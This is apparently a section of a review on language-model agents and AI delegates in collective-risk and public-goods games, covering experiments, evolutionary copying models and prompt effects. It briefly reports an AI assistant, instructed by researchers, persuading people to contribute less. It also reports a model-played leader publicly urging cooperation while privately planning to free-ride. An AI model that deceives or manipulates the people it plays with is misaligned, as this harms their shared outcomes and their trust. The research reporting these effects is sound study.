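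### What if the delegate is faulty?

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) studied mistakes using a mathematical model, without participants. In the model, a person who plays directly may make a mistake in any round. A person who delegates can make mistakes only beforehand, by setting one of the agent's instructions wrongly or picking the wrong agent from a list. The agent then follows its instructions perfectly.

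The model calculates how often groups succeed in the long run if players tend to imitate those who earn more. At a 90% risk, people who program agents do better than people who play directly as long as the chance of each mistake is below about 16%. For people who pick a ready-made agent, the limit is about 45%. The main reason is that even rare mistakes during play let the strategy of never paying spread quickly, while it spreads more slowly when mistakes are made beforehand.

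These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that every kind of error is equally likely, though Terrucha and colleagues had no experimental evidence for this. The second is that the agents never make errors, which fits language models poorly. Grok 4.20 opened with 4 units in about half of its games with scripted partners and with 2 in the rest, so its owner could not have known in advance which of two very different ways it would play.

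### People and agents in one group

In the 2022 experiment, groups of three people and three agents did about as well as groups of six people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had hoped the mixed groups would do better, because they used only agents from configured groups that had reached the target. Participants knew that their group included agents but not which players were agents.

In the successful mixed groups, the agents contributed about 8% more than the people. In the failed groups, agents and people contributed almost equally, yet 12 of the 15 people believed that people had contributed more. Fewer than half of the participants in successful groups believed this. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people blame agents for a failure that both caused.

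Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) used a different mathematical model in *The art of compensation* to study when people would come to rely on such agents. Six players each decide once whether to contribute a tenth of their money, and at least three must contribute to avert the risk. Some are adaptive players, who stand in for people and imitate higher earners. The rest are agents that contribute with a fixed probability.

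In groups of three adaptive players and three agents, the adaptive players contribute when the risk is high and the agents rarely contribute, but stop if the agents usually do. Between these extremes, the group succeeds less often, because the adaptive players have already cut back while the agents still don't contribute often enough. Replacing people with cooperative agents can therefore make a group less successful at high risk, but it helps at low risk, when people would contribute little anyway.

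With two adaptive players and four agents, the adaptive players contribute nothing at any level of risk. This is partly because the model's equations make all the agents in a group contribute together or not at all. The group needs three contributions, so four contributing agents reach the threshold on their own, and two adaptive players cannot reach it without them. An adaptive player's contribution therefore never changes the outcome, and the result is weak evidence about real groups in which some agents contribute and others don't.

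The comparison group also matters. If two people could not reach the target alone, adding four agents can only improve their chances. The same mixed group looks much worse when compared with six people who could have reached the target without agents. Terrucha and colleagues argue that the first comparison is more useful for workplaces that want to support people without replacing them.

### Language models among people

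No published experiment seems to have tested people and language models contributing to the same collective-risk pool. *When Trust Collides* (2025) has people play with language-model agents, but the game is a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where no third player can make up for a free-rider.

The closest experiment used language models as advisers. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people to play in groups of three to five. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens each and the group needed to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose what they had kept in that round. In some groups, each player made a first choice, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds and then made a final choice. The researchers had instructed the assistant to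 encourage either high or low contributions. In half of these conditions, it also tailored its arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about sharing money.

Cooperative advice raised contributions and success rates, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Selfish advice lowered both by more, and its effect lasted much longer, especially when the assistant tailored its arguments. An AI system can therefore increase free-riding in a group without being one of the players.

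People may also treat an AI partner differently just because they know it is an AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested this in a linear public-goods game with 236 participants. In each group, three people played with a scripted program, described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. The label had no detectable effect on how much people contributed, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 5 of the 100 tokens that players received each round.

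Players in that experiment saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had paid what. In the standard collective-risk game, everyone sees each player's payments, and people who know which players are AI agents could single them out for blame or exploitation. Mutzner and colleagues suggest testing whether the AI label matters once people can see what the AI contributes.

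## How reasoning, wording and suggested amounts change contributions

Several studies report that language models free-ride more when they reason in writing before they answer, but most of the evidence comes from games in which a selfish player does best by giving nothing. If the same effect occurred in the collective-risk game, better reasoning could make groups of agents less likely to reach the target.

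### Reasoning models in a linear game

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a linear public-goods game together. In each round, every player joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

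Players had another 20 tokens per round, which the members of one group could spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. Players who did not want sanctions could join the other group.

Each player ended a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed. The study counts any contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. Its figures for human players come from an earlier experiment with the same structure.

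| Player | Reasoning model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions counted as free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
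| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one, but most of the free-riding came from the two o1 models. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount, about half its tokens. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort played only one each because of cost.

Comparing o1-mini with Llama 3.3 does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because different companies built and trained the models. Only o3-mini played at several levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort. This is weak evidence that reasoning raises contributions rather than lowering them, because o3-mini played only one game at the high setting.

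In that game, punishment did more harm than low contributions. Average contributions of 12.6 tokens would have left each player with 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had used sanctions. Players ended with 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. Rewards only move tokens from one player to another, so punishments must have destroyed the missing 10.5 tokens.

Wording also affected o1-mini's contributions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the same game as investment in a community project, the share of o1-mini's contributions that counted as free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. Llama 3.3 contributed as much as before. This check also used a single game per model.

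### When calculation favours paying

In the group without sanctions, a selfish player should give nothing whatever the others do, as long as the group has at least two members. With seven members, each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver. Sanctions can remove the incentive to keep tokens. In a group of seven, a player earns 15.4 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them all, but loses 18 if each of the other six assigns them one punishment token.

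The models' written explanations fit these incentives, although they may not show what determined the models' choices. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini correctly wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama 3.3 justified contributing all 20 tokens partly by arguing that larger contributions would raise its own payoff through the project's earnings. This is a mistake, since it would get back only a fraction of each extra token. It also cited the chance to influence how others used rewards and punishments.

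Some of the ordinary models' generosity may therefore come from poor calculation. A model that calculated better would lose that reason to contribute in a linear game, but it could have a new reason to contribute in the collective-risk game when the risk is 90%.

Reasoning is also linked to selfish play in other games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms. In repeated play, groups with more of them earned less.

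More recent models may no longer differ in this way. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas whether or not their reasoning is enabled. Written reasoning may have made the 2025 models selfish, but newer models seem to be selfish without it.

There is less evidence from threshold games. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of using thinking variants of models, but they averaged results over six games, only one of which was the collective-risk game.

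The 2026 workshop paper *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares two small models in a game where players must contribute for some time before the project returns anything. Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for its reasoning ability, tended to free-ride and its groups stagnated, while groups of Llama3-8B, chosen for its ability to follow instructions, reached the profitable stage. Messages that committed players to exact amounts raised cooperation substantially, but vague slogans helped only a little.

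The paper attributes Qwen2.5-7B's failure to excessive rationality, but it compares two models from different developers, which differ in far more than reasoning ability. The free-riding also may not have been rational, since it kept the free-riders themselves from reaching the profitable stage. A better test would compare one model with its reasoning switched on and off, at risks above and below the pivot.

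### An amount that is already filled in

A form or program that asks an agent for a contribution may already contain a suggested amount. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested how such suggestions affect seven models in a four-player threshold game. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, and can contribute any whole number from 0 to 30. The target is 60, so the fair share is 15.

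The article's main text and supplement describe the rules differently. The main text says that players forfeit their contributions if the group misses the target, and mentions no threat to their savings. In the prompt printed in the supplement, each player starts with 50 units and loses 90% of what they kept if the group misses the target.

If the models received the printed prompt, they were playing a close relative of the collective-risk game, with a certain loss in place of a lottery. Four players who all followed the same suggestion would then do as follows:

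| Suggested amount | Pool if all four follow it | Each player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 60 | 35 |
| 30 | 120 | 20 |

The researchers did not sample many answers from each model. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer, and defined the "net pull" of a suggestion as

net pull = (probability of the amount when it is pre-filled) − (probability of the same amount with no suggestion).

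If a model gives 15 a probability of 0.20 without a suggestion and 0.65 when 15 is pre-filled, the net pull is 0.45. A pull of 1 means the suggestion moved the model from never choosing an amount to always choosing it. A pull near 0 can mean the model ignored the suggestion or would have chosen that amount anyway.

The pull on Llama 3.3 was close to the maximum. When the prompt said that 15 was pre-selected, the pull was 1.00 after rounding, so the model went from almost never choosing the fair share to almost always choosing it. Suggestions of 0 and of 30, twice the fair share, had nearly the same pull, averaging 0.96.

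### Changing one sentence

Montero-Porras and colleagues presented each suggested amount with one of four sentences:

- **Pre-selected:** the value is pre-selected, and the player can change it.
- **Pre-filled:** the value has been pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another.
- **Free choice:** the value is shown by default, and the player should "select whatever number you prefer".
- **System suggestion:** the system suggests the value, and the player should choose a preferred number.

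The table gives each model's net pull in the threshold game, averaged over the suggestions of 0, 15 and 30.

| Model | Pre-selected | Pre-filled | Free choice | System suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
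| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reported average | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The reported averages differ slightly from the column averages because some models lack usable data for some suggestions.

The sentence emphasising free choice weakened the effect of suggestions on every model that responded to them, and removed it for Llama 3.3. The differences among the other three sentences are too small and inconsistent to rank them.

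The pull also depended on the suggested amount. With the "pre-selected" sentence, suggestions of 15 and 30 had an average pull of 0.94 on GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 0.07 for a suggestion of 0. The figures for GPT-5.4 nano were 0.60 and 0.22. Both models already favoured 0 over 15 and 30 without any suggestion, which probably left less room for a suggestion of 0 to strengthen that preference.

In the table above, differences between models account for about 61% of the variation in the pull of a suggestion, and differences between sentences for about 11%. The remaining 28% comes from particular combinations of model and sentence, such as Qwen3.5's strong response to "pre-filled". These threshold-game results, from Montero-Porras and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that wording affects this pull more than the choice of model does. Testing a model with a single sentence can be misleading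 because its response may depend on the wording, but a designer who wants an agent that resists suggestions should also choose the model carefully.

People follow suggestions too. The researchers compared models with people in a second game, in which players take up to 30 tokens from a shared resource. Without a suggestion, people took 14.4 tokens on average in the first round. A suggestion of 11 lowered this to 12.9, or 44% of the way to the suggested amount, and a suggestion of 23 raised it to 19.8, or 63% of the way. On average, the models overshot the lower suggestion, moving 110% of the way, and moved 59% of the way to the higher one, about the same as people.

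In both games, suggested amounts affected contributions less when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30. The ten-round collective-risk game also has three options per round, so a suggested amount might matter less there. The stated goal had a clearer effect in that game. Huynh and colleagues found that telling models to care only about their own payoff reduced most models' contributions at zero risk, while neutral wording did not.

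These tests also don't show whether reasoning makes a model less suggestible, because the researchers switched reasoning off in the GPT models and told all seven models to answer without explanation.

### Models in place of people

Slumbers and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for people in Port of Mars, a collective-risk game in which five players share a settlement. The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. Players receive ten coins per round, which they can spend on restoring health, at one coin per unit, or on personal goals that earn points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

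Leaving aside random events, the fair share is 25/5 = 5 coins a round, half of each player's coins and the same proportion as in the 2008 game. But random events can damage the settlement further, and players don't know in advance which ones may occur. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn points for one player but reduce everyone's health.

All five players were copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, with different personalities described in their prompts. Players described as selfish spent an average of 8.3 coins on health, compared with 40.8 for players described as cooperative. This shows that the model followed the descriptions, but not that it behaved as people would.

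For that comparison, the researchers described four cultural outlooks to the model and used results from an earlier study that had used a questionnaire to sort human players into the same four groups.

| Outlook | Dirty cards used: model | Dirty cards used: people | Health spending: model | Health spending: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% | 13 | 51.4 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% | 17 | 52.5 |
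| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% | 34 | 51.7 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% | 32 | 47.5 |

The model reproduced the ranking for dirty cards exactly. But there were only four groups, so a random ranking would match one time in 24, and the top two human groups were almost tied.

The model's health spending matched people's poorly. The two studies may have measured spending differently, so the levels may not be comparable, but the patterns clearly differ. The four human groups spent similar amounts, while the model spent about twice as much when given a communitarian description. The final scores matched only in part. Hierarchical communitarians tied for second place among people but came last among the models.

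The descriptions may have caused much of this mismatch. One contained the instruction to "prioritise community welfare and collective responsibilities", which is close to telling the model to spend on health. The people in the human study had answered a questionnaire, and nobody had told them to act on their answers. Slumbers and colleagues also suspect that the communitarian descriptions were too strong.

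### Too successful and too different from one another

The model groups also survived much more often than people. In the main experiment by Slumbers and colleagues, 81% of model groups survived. In *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024), 205 students played an online version of the game, and 15 of 41 groups (37%) survived. Among the 33 groups in which software did not replace an absent player, 11 (33%) survived.

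The model groups survived more than twice as often as the student groups, even though their prompts described them as more selfish, on average, than the students. Both studies measured social value orientation, an angle that shows how much weight someone gives to other people's rewards. At 0 degrees a player cares only about their own reward, and at 45 degrees they value their own and others' rewards equally. The five model players had angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, an average of 18. The students averaged 33 degrees in groups that survived and 29 in the others.

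Communication explains only a little of the difference. Without planning meetings, 71% of the model groups still survived, whereas the students could chat throughout the game. The model also wrote all five players' lines for each meeting in a single call, so the meetings were unlike real negotiation.

In both studies, players who cared less about others tended to do better individually. But the personality descriptions affected the model much more than measured personality affected people. The simulated player at −15 degrees spent about 3 coins a round on health and the one at 60 degrees spent about 7, which covered much of the first player's shortfall. In the statistical model that Janssen and colleagues fitted to the students' decisions, the same 75-degree difference corresponds to only about 1.3 coins a round. Using the simulation to predict human behaviour would therefore overestimate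 the effect of personality about threefold.

Groups also survived more often when the prompts told all the players who the leader was. Averaged over the five possible leaders, the survival rate was about 83% in that case and about 67% when only the leader knew or everyone except the leader knew. In one game, a leader at −15 degrees urged the others to put the settlement's health first while privately planning to contribute a minimal amount.

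The researchers had to make some changes to the prompts just to get the model to play competently. It had trouble with the term "time blocks", so they used "coins" instead. It forgot rules when the prompt contained the full game history and played inconsistently when it contained none, so they gave it a summary of the previous round and had it write plans for its later decisions.

The prompt for planning health spending also included example answers. One spent 8 coins when health was low, and others spent 1 or 2 when it was high. These examples showed the model plausible amounts and when to raise them. They may have contributed to the high survival rate, but Slumbers and colleagues did not report a version without them.

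## Which agents spread when successful ones are copied

A company that runs many agents may replace those that earn little with copies of those that earn more, and individual users may switch to whichever assistant has done best for people they know. In the collective-risk game, such copying could hurt everyone, because a player who contributes less than the rest of the group always ends with more money than they do. The harm depends largely on which agents people compare.

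### The copying rule

Evolutionary game theory studies such populations. It asks which behaviour becomes more common when players copy those who do better, instead of asking what a perfectly rational player would choose. In a widely used model, one agent meets another at random, compares earnings, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is the other agent's earnings minus one's own, e is the constant 2.718…, and β sets how strongly copying depends on earnings. If β is 0, an agent copies the other with a probability of 50%, whatever either earned. If β is 1, it copies an agent that earned 2 units more with a probability of 88%, and one that earned 2 units less with a probability of 12%.

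For example, suppose a group has five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players who each pay 20 units and one Qwen3-235B player who skips the last payment. The pool stops at 118 units, and at a 90% risk the expected payoff is 2.2 units for Qwen3-235B and 2 for each of the others. A Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player then copies Qwen3-235B with a probability of 55%, while Qwen3-235B copies a Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player with a probability of 45%. Copying therefore slightly favours Qwen3-235B, even though its missed payment lowered each other player's expected payoff by 18 units.

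### When contributors can spread

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, studied copying in a one-round version of the game. Each player contributes either a fixed fraction c of their money or nothing. If fewer than M of a group's N players contribute, all of them lose the rest with probability p. In a very large population that forms groups at random, contributing spreads whenever

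p × D > c,

where D is the probability that exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 players contribute. In that case one more contribution decides whether the group succeeds. The left side is therefore the average share of a player's money that contributing saves, and the right side is what it costs.

In the main example, three of six players must contribute a tenth of their money. If a share x of the population contributes, the chance that a player's contribution is decisive, D, is 10x²(1 − x)³, which is never more than 0.35. Contributors can therefore spread only if the risk is above 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. A group gains from having three contributors whenever the risk is above 5%, so between 5% and 29%, copying eliminates contributions that would have benefited the group.

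Solving the condition at three levels of risk gives the following:

| Risk | Contributors spread once their share exceeds | They stop spreading at | Groups that then reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | – | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 90% | 13% | 72% | 95% |

Free-riders never disappear, because once contributors are common, a group usually has enough of them to reach the threshold without one more. If a large population starts below the lower share, contributors die out even at a 90% risk. In a population of 50, however, random changes of strategy and copying errors can push contributors above that share. Santos and Pacheco found that at high risk such a population spends most of its time with contributors in the majority, whatever share it starts with.

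Fair-sharers need only a small initial share of the population to spread here because the target is easy to reach. In the 2008 game, by contrast, all six players must pay to reach the target if each pays either 20 euros or nothing. At a 90% risk of loss, fair-sharers in that game spread only if they start at about 64% of the population.

Small groups also help contributors, because each player is more likely to be decisive. If half the group must contribute, the chance of being decisive, D, can reach 44% in a group of four but only about 12% in a group of 48. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local climate agreements may work better than world summits. But in their model every group has its own target and its own lottery, so a small group that succeeds is safe even if other groups fail. If safety depended on the whole world's total, dividing people into small groups would not make anyone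 more decisive.

They also fixed the risk in advance, whereas a real danger may grow when people neglect it. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets the risk and the cost of cooperating change with the level of cooperation. Cooperation can then be stable even at low risk if it costs very little. But universal free-riding, with both the risk and the cost at their highest, is always a possible outcome. The outcome depends partly on how many players cooperate at the start.

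### Waiting and paying late

A one-round model cannot show when players should pay. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) simulated all ten rounds of the 2008 game. For each round, a strategy specifies a pool level and two payments, one to make if the pool has reached that level and one to make if it hasn't. Players play many games per generation. Those with higher average payoffs leave more copies in the next generation, and the copied strategies occasionally change at random.

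At a 10% risk, contributions quickly fell to zero. At 90%, players came to pay half their money on average, and more than 80% of groups reached the target. The strategy that spread was to pay nothing for five rounds and then the maximum of 4 euros in each of the last five. Players who used it did better than those who paid a fair share of 2 euros in every round.

When Abou Chakra and Traulsen started populations with everyone using the same strategy, late payment lasted longer at high risk than any alternative they tested, including never paying. Paying steadily costs the same 20 euros as paying late, but a newcomer who pays less can rely on steady payers to make up the difference. Nobody can make it up after five rounds without any payments.

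How long players wait depends on the rules. In the simulation, the fair share is 10 units and players can normally pay at most 2 per round. When the maximum was 1, they had to pay in every round, and when it was 5, they waited until the ninth round. When early payments earned enough interest, players paid mostly in the first half of the game. Making the target uncertain reduced the share of games that succeeded from 95% to 80% or 50%, depending on the amount of uncertainty.

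An early round can help players reach the target, even if those who wait do best. Hilbe and colleagues compared one round with two in their two-player game. They started 20,000 populations with random mixes of strategies and let the more successful strategies spread. At an 80% risk, 63% of the populations came to reach the target with one round, and more than 95% did with two.

Players in a one-round game can only choose whether to contribute, but a second round also lets them choose when. Some wait to see whether their partner contributes first, and an early contribution persuades them to join in. Once cooperation is common, late contributors do better because partners have less chance to exploit them, so early contributions become rarer. Early contributors were the largest group at risks between one half and about two thirds, while players at higher risks tended to wait.

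Hilbe and colleagues also simulated groups of different sizes, with six rounds and an 80% risk. Pairs almost always reached the target, but groups of 12 usually failed. Adding rounds helped, though some groups still failed with 12 rounds and a risk close to 100%.

The simulated players put off their payments much more than the students did in 2008. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the students played only once, whereas the simulated populations learned over many generations. Both sets of simulations assume that players respond only to the pool, not to individual payments, and that random changes keep producing new strategies. The second assumption fits language models poorly if users only choose among existing models, because a strategy that none of those models plays can't spread.

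### Selection among five language models

Huynh and colleagues applied the copying rule to their five models, using the average payoffs from self-play and from groups that mixed two models rather than running new games. Each agent plays in groups of six with partners picked at random from the population, and copying depends on average earnings over those groups, with β set to 1 per unit of money. New models appear so rarely that each one either takes over the population or disappears before the next arrives. The calculation gives each model a long-run weight, which is the proportion of time it makes up the whole population.

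With a population of six, all the agents play in one group, and Qwen3-235B has the largest weight because it contributes least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, the target is reached in 47% of games, compared with 76% if every model had the same weight. Qwen3-235B almost never succeeds in self-play, so a 47% success rate means that it has at most slightly more than half of the weight and that copying doesn't eliminate the other models.

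In a population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that pays exactly the fair share, has the largest weight at risks of 50% and 90%. It already takes the lead at seven or eight agents. At a 10% risk, Qwen3-235B has the largest weight in both populations.

#### Why a few more agents reverse the result

As a simplified example, suppose one Qwen3-235B player that always contributes 18 units joins a population of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players that always contribute 20. Every group that includes the Qwen3-235B player contributes only 118 units in total and fails, while every other group succeeds.

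In a population of six, every Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player is in the group that fails. In a population of 30, each Gemini player has five partners from among the 29 other agents, so it plays with Qwen3-235B, whose group fails every time, in only 5/29 (17%) of its games.

| Risk | Qwen3-235B expects | Gemini expects, population of 6 | Gemini expects, population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
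| 50% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 16.9 |

At a 90% risk, a population of seven is enough for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to do better than Qwen3-235B. Its players then meet Qwen3-235B in five games out of six, and their expected payoff averages 5 units, compared with 2.2 for Qwen3-235B. At a 10% risk, players lose so little on average when the group fails that Qwen3-235B stays ahead even in a population of 30. Players who contributed nothing would do far better, with an expected payoff of 36 units, but none of the five models does this at a 10% risk under the original prompt.

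When a single Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player joins 29 Qwen3-235B players, all the groups fail. At a 90% risk, the newcomer's expected payoff is 2 units and the others' is 2.2, a gap small enough for the newcomer to spread by luck. A single Qwen3-235B player among 29 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players is almost 15 units behind and has practically no chance of spreading. This difference helps explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has more weight in the larger population. The real games were less regular than this example, since groups with one Qwen3-235B player and five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players sometimes succeeded.

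#### When the result is fragile

The same models led when Huynh and colleagues resampled the games, made copying depend more strongly on earnings, or enlarged the population further. The result did not hold when copying depended only weakly on earnings, because luck then mattered more than payoffs. It also did not hold when they removed one of the models, because each model's weight depends on which others it can displace and which can displace it.

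Adding a model could matter just as much. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite plays like the steady fair-sharers that lost to late payers in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations. None of its four rivals waits and then pays its full share at the end, and Qwen3-235B does nearly the opposite, paying steadily and then stopping. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's success in the larger population therefore doesn't show that a fixed fair share would survive against every strategy a future model might use.

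All the payoffs also come from runs with the original prompt. The wording affects how often Qwen3-235B skips the last payment, so another prompt could change its earnings and those of its partners.

### Strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues studied copying in much larger groups, of up to 64 agents. Asking a language model for every decision would have been expensive at that scale, so they had each model write its strategy in advance, first in plain language and then as a program that played without further help. This also lets a developer read and test a strategy before using it.

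Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all with low reasoning effort, each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for the threshold game. The prompts for collective strategies used the words "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and those for selfish strategies used "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish".

In each of 20 rounds, a player either contributes or keeps 1 unit. If at least half the group contributes, every player receives 2 units, including those who kept theirs. Players see only how many others contributed in the previous round, not who they were. For a group of four, the payoffs per round are:

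| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total | Position in the attainable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 | 71% |

The last column shows Willis and colleagues' measure of welfare, which runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

#### Why collective strategies overpay

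The group does best when exactly half its members contribute, so an agent that cares about the group should sometimes keep its money. The collective strategies usually contributed anyway. Across all possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game, those from GPT-5.4 Mini contributed 91% of the time, those from Claude Haiku 4.5 79% and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 70%. The selfish strategies contributed between 19% and 24% of the time.

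Dividing the work would be hard even for well-designed strategies. If all four players contributed in the last round, two of them should stop, but anonymous players who can't communicate have no way to agree on which two. If all four stop, the group fails. Contributing every time avoids that danger but wastes some contributions.

As a result, groups did best when only about half their members used collective strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups achieved high welfare with about 40% collective strategies, while GPT-5.4 Mini's needed about 45% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's about 50%. Surplus contributions also help selfish strategies spread, because a free-rider in a group with more contributors than it needs gets 3 units instead of 2 without putting the group's success at risk.

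#### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to find out which strategies would spread. Each user had a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in random groups. The user then compared earnings with one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude, though not the exact program. In rare cases, users changed their model or attitude at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

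| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a collective attitude | 18% | 9% |
| Users with GPT-5.4 Mini and a selfish attitude | 38% | 80% |
| Welfare | 57% | 23% |
| Welfare if nobody ever contributed | 14% | 24% |

The last row follows from the rules. It shows that groups of 64 ended up slightly worse off than if every member had always kept their money, because the few who still contributed mostly wasted what they gave.

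The rules of the game make this outcome likely. A contribution costs 1 unit and brings the contributor 2 if it is decisive, so it is worthwhile on average only when the chance of being decisive is above one half. If the other players each contribute at random with the same probability, that chance is at most 44% in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64. Strategies that react to the previous round can contribute when the chance is higher, but the number of earlier contributors only roughly predicts whether one more will be needed.

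Small groups helped the collective attitude spread less in this game than in the other two that Willis and colleagues tested. In groups of four, it reached 40% of users in a linear public-goods game and 56% in a game with a shared natural resource. They attribute the benefit of small groups to group selection, in which successful groups spread their members' strategies. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of collective agents, and these may earn enough to make up for what other collective agents lose to free-riders. In the threshold game, however, members of a group in which everyone contributes earn 2 units each, less than the average of 2.5 in a group with two contributors and two free-riders.

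The simulated users also responded only mildly to earnings. Willis and colleagues rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and set β, the strength of selection, to 1, so even the largest possible payoff gap led to copying only 73% of the time. Changing β altered the exact results, but large groups remained at greater risk. The users had no brand loyalty or switching costs, and their agents could neither communicate nor build reputations.

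### Larger groups and larger populations

"Larger" means different things in these two studies. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and increased the number of agents to draw them from, which helped the fair-share model. Willis and colleagues kept 512 users and increased the group size, which left 8 groups instead of 128 and harmed contributors. So in both studies, contributors did better when each group was a small part of the population, as Santos and Pacheco had found in their model.

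This doesn't fully explain the difference, because selfish users were also a large majority when Willis and colleagues formed groups of four. The damage a free-rider does also matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's groups raise exactly 120 units, so a single missed contribution leaves the group short of the target, and the free-rider suffers too. Collective strategies in the two-choice game contribute more than necessary, so a free-rider can often do well at no risk. Contributing extra protects a group against an unreliable member, but it also rewards agents that deliberately contribute less.

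Huynh and colleagues report that in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), prompts became uncooperative when selection acted on individual agents but stayed cooperative when it acted on whole groups. They do not name the game in their summary, so the result supports group selection in general and not a specific claim about collective risk.

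A user who looks only at individual earnings could be misled by comparing agents within a single group, where the agent that paid least always looks best. Qwen3-235B looks slightly better than its partners when it plays with five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players at a 90% risk, yet its owner could expect 20 units by replacing it with a sixth Gemini player. Average earnings over many groups with different partners would reveal this, provided that most of the other agents pay their share.

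Users can also judge agents by what they actually earned in a few games. The selection analysis by Huynh and colleagues uses expected payoffs, but real users see the result of the lottery. When a group misses its target and the risk of loss is 90%, everyone ends with nothing nine times in ten, so users can't tell from the earnings which agent missed the payment. The other time, the agent that paid least ends with the most.
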